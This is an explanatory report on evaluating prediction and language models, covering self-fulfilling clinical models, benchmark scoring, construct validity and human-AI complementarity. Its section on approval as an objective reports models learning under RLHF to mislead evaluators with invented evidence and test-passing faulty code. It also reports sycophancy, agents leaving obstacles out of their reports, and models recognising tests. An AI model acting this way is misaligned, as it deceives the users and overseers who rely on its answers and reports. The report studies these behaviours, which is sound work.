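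In one hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

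Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and at first gives them all radiotherapy. In the first group, 40% survive for six months with treatment, but only 20% would without it. In the second group, 60% survive either way. A model trained on the hospital's records therefore predicts 40% survival for the first group and 60% for the second. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

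| | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | Average survival | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 40 | 60 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Doctors follow the model | 20 | 60 | 40% | 0.71 |

Because the model gives only two different predictions, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. At first both shares are 60%, so the AUROC is 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had the higher prediction and 80 of the 120 non-survivors (67%) had the lower one, so the AUROC is 0.71. The AUROC improves because the new policy causes 20 more deaths.

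Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model used with a given threshold self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. They call it harmful if some group of patients has a worse expected outcome under the new policy than under the old one. Their main result covers a simple setting in which a single yes-or-no characteristic, such as fast or slow growth, divides the patients into two groups. Doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, the new policy treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, the model is self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. The cancer example meets this condition because the predicted outcome is survival, and radiotherapy never lowers the chance of it.

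The result doesn't depend on how well the model discriminated in the original records, so a hospital can't rule out a harmful policy by validating the model more thoroughly on old data, even data from other hospitals.

In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so the AUROC rises if the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer together. Whether a rise or a fall is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

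| Doctors used to treat | Doctors now treat only patients with | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | a good prognosis | harm | benefit |
| nobody | a good prognosis | benefit | harm |
| everyone | a poor prognosis | benefit | harm |
| nobody | a poor prognosis | harm | benefit |

The last row covers the reverse of the cancer example. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody and then used the model to find the patients most likely to die. Treating those with fast-growing tumours would raise average survival from 40% to 50%, and the AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, not for approving new models.

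They also ran simulations with moderate treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help patients on average. Some of the harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't require extreme conditions, but the simulations used no patient data, so they can't show how common it is in hospitals.

### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration does get worse in the cancer example. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. More generally, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if each group's treatment stays the same or changes without affecting the group's outcome.

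The proof is short. Let $\mu_0(x)$ be the survival rate of group $x$ under the old policy and $\mu_f(x)$ its survival rate under the new one. A model that is calibrated on the old records, and gives each group its own prediction, must predict $\mu_0(x)$. It remains calibrated only if $\mu_f(x)=\mu_0(x)$. Now let $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_f(x)$ be 1 if the old and new policies treat the group and 0 if they don't, and let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the group's survival rates with and without treatment. Then

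$$\mu_f(x)-\mu_0(x)=\big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(p_1(x)-p_0(x)\big).$$

The left side is zero only if one of the factors on the right is zero, meaning that either the treatment didn't change or it has no effect. For fast-growing tumours, the right side is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2, which is the fall in survival from 40% to 20%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong when the treatment itself has drawbacks. Suppose the hospital had instead used the model to withdraw radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would stay at 40% and 60%, so calibration would remain perfect, yet 100 patients would avoid side effects with no additional deaths. This was the hospital's original aim. The theorem shows that the predicted outcome hasn't changed, but other outcomes can also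 matter to the patient.

A loss of calibration is just as ambiguous, since it occurs whether the new policy saves patients or harms them. The usual response is to update the model, which can make a harmful policy permanent. If the hospital retrained its model after withdrawing radiotherapy from the wrong patients, the new predictions would be 20% and 60%, with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. Doctors would then have even more reason to think that treating fast-growing tumours was futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from US and European drug regulators on monitoring AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

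### Choosing the target from the purpose

Developers can avoid predicting a poor proxy by starting from what the programme is meant to achieve. Care management mainly prevents sudden deterioration that leads to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it increases some other spending. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore suggest predicting avoidable spending or active chronic conditions rather than total spending.

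This requires data on the outcome that matters, which is often stored in a different system from the data that is easiest to get. At the hospital, the researchers had to link insurance claims to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Even then, a count of diagnosed conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

If measuring the true target for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it for a subset, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare models trained on the stand-in. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three health targets from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. AEquity still needs some records of every candidate target.

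Sometimes nobody can observe the true target. For example, courts have no complete record of who reoffends, because the police never learn of many crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore simulated offending for 25,918 people arrested for felonies, under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime. Adding neighbourhood as an input helped under some assumptions and hurt under others. These simulations can't settle which inputs to use, but they show developers which assumption the choice depends on.

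### Predicting the outcome under each action

A doctor choosing between actions needs a prediction for each one, which is called prediction under intervention. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, the model would give 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. For a slow-growing tumour, it would give 60% for both. The doctor can then weigh the gain in survival, which is 20 percentage points for the fast-growing tumour and zero for the slow-growing one, against the side effects.

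The hospital in the example could not build this model from its own records, however many it had, because it had given every patient radiotherapy. Developers need records of both treated and untreated patients for every kind of patient whose treatment might change.

Records that contain both can still mislead. If doctors tend to give radiotherapy to fitter patients, treated patients will live longer even if the treatment does nothing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore call for either large, good-quality randomised trials with detailed information about patients before treatment, or observational data with no unobserved confounding. No unobserved confounding means that researchers have recorded everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Researchers can use medical knowledge to argue that their records meet this condition, but they can't confirm it from the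 data.

Randomised experiments still need large samples. The student-aid experiment was big enough to measure the average effect precisely, but its estimates for different kinds of student were noisy, and most medical trials are much smaller. The practical choice is often to combine a well-estimated risk with a simple assumption about the effect, as Athey and colleagues did, but the assumption then needs testing.

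### Testing the policy

An evaluator can also skip the accuracy of the predictions and estimate what would happen if everyone followed a rule based on them. Data from an existing randomised trial are enough for this. Let $\pi(X)$ be 1 if the rule would treat a person and 0 if not, $T$ be 1 if the trial did treat that person and 0 if not, and $p$ be the probability of treatment in the trial. The average outcome under the rule is

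$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\pi(X)\,\frac{T}{p}\,Y+\big(1-\pi(X)\big)\,\frac{1-T}{1-p}\,Y\right].$$

When $p$ is one half, the formula keeps the people who happened to get what the rule would have chosen for them, counts each of them twice, and drops everyone else. Athey and colleagues used a refined version of this method to produce the student-aid results. They split the students into ten groups and tested each rule only on students whose data had not been used to build it. The method compares rules fairly even if the effect estimates behind them are poor, as the causal forest's partly were.

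Applied to the 200 cancer patients, a large enough trial of radiotherapy would give these results.

| Policy | Patients who get radiotherapy | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 200 | 100 |
| Treat those with good predicted survival | 100 | 80 |
| Treat 100 patients chosen by lot | 100 | 90 |
| Treat those with the largest effect | 100 | 100 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 80 |

Following the survival model saves no more lives than treating nobody, but exposes 100 patients to side effects. Treating only the patients for whom radiotherapy has the largest effect saves as many lives as treating everyone, with half the radiotherapy. The hospital could not have learned this from the model's AUROC or calibration.

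The calculation assumes that doctors follow the rule exactly. To account for how they actually respond, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

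## How written answers are scored

Evaluators can check a risk model's numerical output against what later happened, but usually nobody records what the reader did with a language model's text. Evaluators therefore score the text itself by checking it against an answer key, asking people which of two answers they prefer, marking it against a list of criteria, or comparing it with a professional's work.

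### Two answers to one question

Suppose an employee has been offered a job that pays 500 more a month and asks a language model whether to resign today or wait. The employee uploads the current contract, which grants a 6,000 bonus to anyone who has not resigned by the end of the month. Resigning today would bring the higher salary a month sooner, which is worth 500, but would forfeit the bonus, so waiting is better by 5,500.

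Answer A congratulates the employee, explains the notice period, holiday pay and pension transfer, and ends with a draft resignation letter. Every statement in it is correct, but it leaves out the bonus. Answer B is short and blunt. It miscounts the unused holiday by a day, which doesn't affect the choice, but it opens with the date after which the employee can resign without losing the bonus.

An employee who relies on A resigns today, and one who relies on B waits. If the employee would have waited anyway, A has a decision value of −5,500 and B has a decision value of zero. If the employee would have resigned today anyway, A has a decision value of zero and B has a decision value of 5,500.

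### Exam accuracy

An exam consists of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. An examiner might ask how much notice the contract requires and how much holiday is left. Answer A gets both right and answer B gets one, so A scores 100% and B scores 50%. A question about the bonus would raise B's score, but the examiner would have to know beforehand that the bonus mattered.

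Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When Phan and colleagues released it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Some other exams can hardly separate the best models from each other because their scores are already close to the maximum. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

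The conditions of the test also affect the score. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's published figures were the highest scores across effort settings, which control how long the model works on a problem. Someone who uses a lower setting may get worse answers. Picking the highest score also tends to overstate accuracy, because scores vary partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 70% at each of five settings, and each setting were tested independently on 100 questions, the best score would average about 75%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's technical documentation did not always explain its evaluations properly.

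Exams test whether a model can produce a known answer to a well-posed question, but not whether it would raise the right point unprompted or whether a reader would use the answer well. An Oxford study of medical advice tested whether readers used the answers well.

### Preference ratings

For questions with no single right answer, evaluators can show people two answers without naming the models and ask which they prefer. They often convert the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. If two models have ratings $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers the first is

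$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_2-R_1)/400}}.$$

Evaluators can use the same formula when a model makes the comparisons. The company Artificial Analysis applies Elo ratings to votes on interactive 3D scenes and to comparisons of office work. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers tasks from 44 occupations. In the latest ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full is second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 9-point lead is expected to win about 51% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5's rating has a margin of error of 26 points either way, and that interval overlaps those of the next five entries, so the order at the top is uncertain.

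Elo ratings only measure models relative to one another. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, and the ratings predict that the leader will win about 82% of comparisons with it. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any of these predictions. A model can therefore have a high rating because judges prefer its work to other models' work, even if none of that work is good enough to use.

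Voters also miss errors that they lack the information to notice. A voter who hasn't read the employee's contract can't tell that answer A leaves out the bonus, and will probably prefer that answer because it is fuller and friendlier.

### Expert rubrics with a model as judge

A rubric is a list of criteria that experts write for a task. Because reading thousands of answers takes too long, evaluators often have another language model do the marking. In HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote the rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. A simple rubric score is

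$$S=\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose an employment adviser writes ten criteria for the contract question, one of which is the bonus. Answer A meets every criterion except the bonus, and answer B meets the bonus criterion and six others. With equal weights, A scores 90% and B scores 70%. B scores higher than A if the bonus counts more than three times as much as each other criterion. If it counts ten times as much, B scores 84% and A scores 47%. With equal weights, as with accuracy for a classifier, a serious failure counts the same as a trivial one.

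*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. A language model played a teenager or an adult in six-turn conversations with the tested model, and a judge model scored whether the tested model showed a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%.

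In 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, most experts agreed with the judge. Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, was 0.667. Random errors by the judge would mostly cancel out in a comparison of models, but a judge that consistently favoured one style of answer could change the ranking. The conversations had no real users, so the results show how the models behaved but not how they affected people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say evaluators should ultimately relate these behaviours to validated human outcomes.

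Under some rubrics, a single failure overrides everything else. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination (an invented fact that matters to the task), even if it meets every criterion. This rule would not penalize answer A, which invents nothing, but an equivalent rule for omissions would, if the rubric's writer had identified the bonus as essential.

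### Comparison with a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can match professionals on tasks from the professionals' own work. The tasks come from people in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled and numbered. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

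The professional therefore won about 26% of comparisons. Counting ties as wins makes the headline figure generous, since a model that tied every comparison would score 100%. A professional's work is a more useful standard than another model's because a client might otherwise have bought it. But some people, like the employee with the job offer, might otherwise have asked a friend or nobody.

Graders also see the work before anyone has used it. If an attractive stage plan has two monitor numbers swapped, people may not notice the mistake until they are at the venue.

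In the contract example, the professional's work could be a full memo from an employment adviser. A careful grader would prefer the memo to both answers, since it mentions the bonus and gets the holiday right. A hurried grader might rate A equal to the memo and mark B down for being too short.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam on notice and holiday | 100% | 50% |
| Vote by someone who hasn't read the contract | probably wins | probably loses |
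| Rubric with equal weights | 90% | 70% |
| Rubric with the bonus weighted ten times | 47% | 84% |
| Comparison with the memo, careful grader | loses | loses |
| Comparison with the memo, hurried grader | may tie | loses |
| Decision value if the employee would have waited | −5,500 | 0 |
| Decision value if the employee would have resigned | 0 | 5,500 |

Only the rubric that gives the bonus extra weight ranks the answers by their value to the employee.

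### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures the ability it is named after, a property they call construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences, and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini then narrowed the set to 522, of which 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

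The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the metric and its creators' claims. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Creators define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
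| At least some tasks are artificial | 40.7% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scoring uses exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scoring uses a model as judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Scoring uses human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Creators report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Creators compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Creators give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

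Even among the definitions that creators gave, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". A second reviewer checked 46 of the articles, and average chance-adjusted agreement was only 0.524. Small differences between these percentages therefore mean little, but the shortage of real-world tasks and statistical tests is too large to result from inconsistent coding.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

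- Define the phenomenon precisely.
- Measure only that phenomenon, so that a model doesn't lose marks for, say, an unusual answer format.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Exams that ban calculators use convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model handles awkward ones.
- State the limitations of any reused dataset.
- Prepare for contamination, which occurs when test questions or similar material get into a model's training data. Models have done markedly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K.
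- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures something that matters in practice.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released but didn't publish at these conferences, and its sample ends before HealthBench and GDPval, which both use more realistic tasks. A benchmark could also follow all eight recommendations and still not measure decision value. For example, a valid reading comprehension test would correctly show that answer A contains no misreading of the contract.

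### The case for these scores

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in a comparison of different kinds of evidence that scoring is cheap to repeat and can be done the same way for every model. Once a benchmark exists, evaluators can rerun it with small changes to see how much their methods affect the result. Randomised trials with real users are closer to how people use models in practice but very expensive, and a developer who tests a new version every week can't run one each time.

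Rankings have also helped researchers find better methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's clear win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed for the article, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

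Low scores can be more informative than high ones. A model that gets most questions about drug interactions wrong is unlikely to give good advice about them, so an exam can rule it out. A high score only shows that the model could give good advice if the user asked the right question and understood the answer.

Models that rank one way on one test may rank differently on another. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's composite index. On GDPval-AA, Opus leads Gemini by 133 points, enough to win about 68% of comparisons between them.

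Points on the composite index also have no fixed value to users. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54 a task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at $4. Whether three points justify paying $22.54 more per task depends on what better work is worth to the buyer. The same article reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called Astra basically unusable eight minutes after its release, and that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found it very unstable and odd. A few early impressions are weak evidence about most users, but they show that people can dislike working with a model that ranks second.

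### When approval becomes the objective

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Approval therefore stands in for the real goal, as health spending did in the hospital programme.

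Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

$$\text{approval}=a\,h+(1-a)\,f.$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 50%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, and evaluators then approve 55% of them, the approval rate rises to 65% although the model is no more accurate. Developers who watched only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

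In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their judgements with the known right answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18.3 points for programming problems. Although the researchers had not trained the model to deceive anyone, it learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people ran. People with more time would probably have caught more errors, but many users spend no longer than these participants did.

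Flattery is another way to win approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

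*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how flattery from AI models affects people's choices. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments show that answers can get higher preference ratings even when they make people less likely to reconsider, but not that each person chose badly, since some may have been in the right.

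Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is a commentator's opinion, based on user reports and a personal reading of the evidence. Scoring flattery with a rubric is also difficult because, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out, experts who agree that flattery is harmful may disagree about where appropriate encouragement ends.

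### What the answer leaves out

A sceptical reader can often recognise flattery, but omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to know what is missing. Omissions matter more as people hand whole tasks to AI agents and read only the final report. If an agent can't open one of the files it needs for a company's accounts and leaves this out of its report, the manager may send out incomplete accounts.

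In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

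The improvement in Codex suggests that the models could often report the obstacles but didn't by default. Training on approval may partly explain this, since people tend to prefer a report of finished work to a report of a missing file, but the tests don't identify the cause.

The tests may also understate how much models leave out, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

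Evaluators can measure omissions only if they know what the report should contain. They can create an obstacle themselves, for example by deleting a file or breaking a search tool, and then check whether the model mentions it. For the contract question, they could write a clause that reverses the best choice and count how often answers mention it. This takes more work than marking the statements already in an answer, because someone has to identify which facts would change the decision.

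### Self-reported and measured benefit

Researchers can ask users how much a model helped them, rather than score the text. In 2025 METR compared such reports with measured results. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), a difference of 39 percentage points.

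That result is for the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither rules out a small slowdown.

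METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only weak evidence of how much.

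Self-reports are much more optimistic. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. The researcher completes that task ten times as fast, but gains nothing if the dashboard is worth only as much to the project as an hour of their usual work.

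The value question is closer to decision value, but respondents still have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

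The trial and the survey can't be combined by subtracting 39 points from everyone's estimate, because they covered different people, tools and quantities. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, experiments that give everyone the same fixed tasks, and experiments that assign each developer to work always or never with AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

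## Whether the output adds to what the person already knows

The people in METR's survey had to imagine what they would have achieved without AI. Evaluators can avoid this by recording what people decide before they see a model's output, then calculating how much better an ideal user who knew those decisions could do by also seeing the output. This can change which model looks best, because an expert gains little from an accurate model that uses information the expert already has.

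### Two models for one doctor

Suppose the clinic's doctor, working unaided, refers 6 of the 10 ill patients and 14 of the 90 healthy ones. A missed illness counts as a loss of 9 and a needless referral as a loss of 1, so the doctor's decisions have a total loss of 50, compared with 90 for the best policy without any information.

The clinic can buy one of two models. Model C reads the same notes as the doctor and flags the same 20 patients. Model D reads a blood test that the doctor doesn't use, and flags 25 patients, 5 of whom are ill. The table splits the patients by the doctor's decision and model D's output.

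| | Model D flags | Model D doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor refers | 2 ill, 4 healthy | 4 ill, 10 healthy |
| Doctor doesn't refer | 3 ill, 16 healthy | 1 ill, 60 healthy |

The 19 patients whom only model D flags have a 16% chance of being ill, which is above the 10% threshold. Referring them too finds 3 more illnesses, which lowers the total cost by 27, and adds 16 needless referrals, which raise it by 16. The total cost falls from 50 to 39.

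| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 75% |
| Value to someone with no other information | 40 | 25 |
| Cost if the doctor follows only the model | 50 | 65 |
| Lowest cost if the doctor combines both | 50 | 39 |
| Gain for the doctor | 0 | 11 |

Someone with no other information should choose model C, but this doctor should choose model D. The doctor gains only by combining model D's output with their own judgement, because following model D alone would raise the cost to 65.

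### The rational benchmark and complementary information

The first term in the formula for the value of information is the rational benchmark $R(V)$, the best expected payoff an ideal user could get from a signal $V$.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats a person's own decisions as such a signal. Let $H$ be the decisions the person makes without the model. Then $R(H)$ is the best payoff available to an ideal user who sees only those decisions and knows how often each kind turns out well. It can be higher than the payoff the person actually got. For example, if a doctor consistently referred the patients who didn't need it and not the ones who did, an ideal user would reverse the doctor's decisions.

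Complementary information is the gain from adding the model's output $V$ to that signal:

$$R(H,V)-R(H).$$

In the clinic, $R(H)$ is −50. Adding model C leaves it at −50, and adding model D raises it to −39, so the complementary information is 0 for C and 11 for D. Conversely, the doctor adds 0 to C and 26 to D.

The method assumes that any information a person uses eventually shows up as differences in their decisions. Complementary information therefore includes facts that the person had but didn't use. If the blood test had been in the doctor's notes all along, model D would still get 11. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show how sure the person was, so evaluators learn more by asking for a probability.

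*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a stricter comparison by subtracting the payoff of whichever does better alone, the person or the model. This matters when the model is much better than the person, because the person may gain a lot from using the model without improving on it.

### Overlap between people and models

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* that the ratio of the value a model adds to what a person already knows to the model's value when used alone can be any number from zero upwards. This ratio is 0 for model C and 0.44 for model D. It can exceed 1 when a decision needs more evidence than the person or the model has alone. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk, and the doctor and the model each have an independent finding that multiplies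 the odds of disease by 15. One finding raises the risk to only 1.5%, which is too low to justify treatment. Both findings together raise it to 18%, which is high enough.

According to the same paper, if a model draws on a fixed pool of sources, the share of its information that the person already has stays roughly constant as the model learns more from that pool. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a clinic worried about overlap should look for a model with different sources.

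People and models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people answered 62.5% of questions about AI safety correctly and a model answered 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored more than ten percentage points above either. That score assumes knowledge of the right answers, so it is not a rational benchmark. The researchers' rules for choosing between the collected answers improved little on the better source. Mistakes were more correlated between two different models (0.60) than between a model and the people (0.41), so a second model would have added less than the people could.

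A model's stated confidence can also add information that its accuracy doesn't measure. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI adviser was right 66% of the time. The more clearly an adviser's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, the more the person and adviser together improved on the better of the two working alone.

### Estimating the gain from records

An ideal user knows the joint distribution of decisions, outputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination occurs. For the clinic, the table of 100 patients is enough to calculate this. With probabilities, images or text, hardly any two cases match, so Guo and colleagues estimate the distribution in four steps:

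1. Collect cases that include the person's unaided decision, the model's output and the true outcome.
2. Train one algorithm to predict the outcome from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the output together.
3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each prediction.
4. Score both actions against the true outcome, and average the difference over all cases.

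The evaluator has to test the algorithms on cases they were not trained on. The evaluator also has to check the algorithms' calibration, because a low calibration error limits how much miscalibration can lower the estimate.

The estimate still depends on the algorithm. When the researchers estimated the value of the same chest X-ray data with three algorithms, they got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. An evaluator who finds a small difference between two models should therefore repeat the calculation with another algorithm.

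If the payoff is uncertain, the evaluator can repeat steps 3 and 4 at every decision threshold and see whether the same model always adds more.

### Chest X-rays and deepfake videos

Guo and colleagues applied the method to predicting heart dysfunction from chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Two blood tests later confirmed or ruled out the condition, and each prediction was scored as 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability. The researchers trained five image models and compared them on 12,229 other X-rays. They represented the human's information with radiologists' written reports, which a program converted into lists of symptoms marked present, absent or uncertain.

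Every model added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports, and the reports added information to every model. The models performed similarly on standard metrics. For example, Inception v3 had an AUROC of 0.76 and SwinTransformer had 0.78. But VisionTransformer added the most information at every threshold and Inception v3 added the least, so a hospital could rank these two without first agreeing on how to weigh different kinds of errors.

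The 20% figure probably overstates what the models would add for a doctor. The radiologists were describing images, not predicting blood tests, and a treating doctor would also know the patient's history.

The deepfake analysis used an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine. They gave a probability, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured the value of each source of information as a share of the value available from all the judgements together with seven features of the videos, such as blurriness.

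| Source | Share of the available value |
|---|---|
| People's first answers | about 15% |
| The model's predictions | about 65% |
| People's answers after seeing the model | about 30% |

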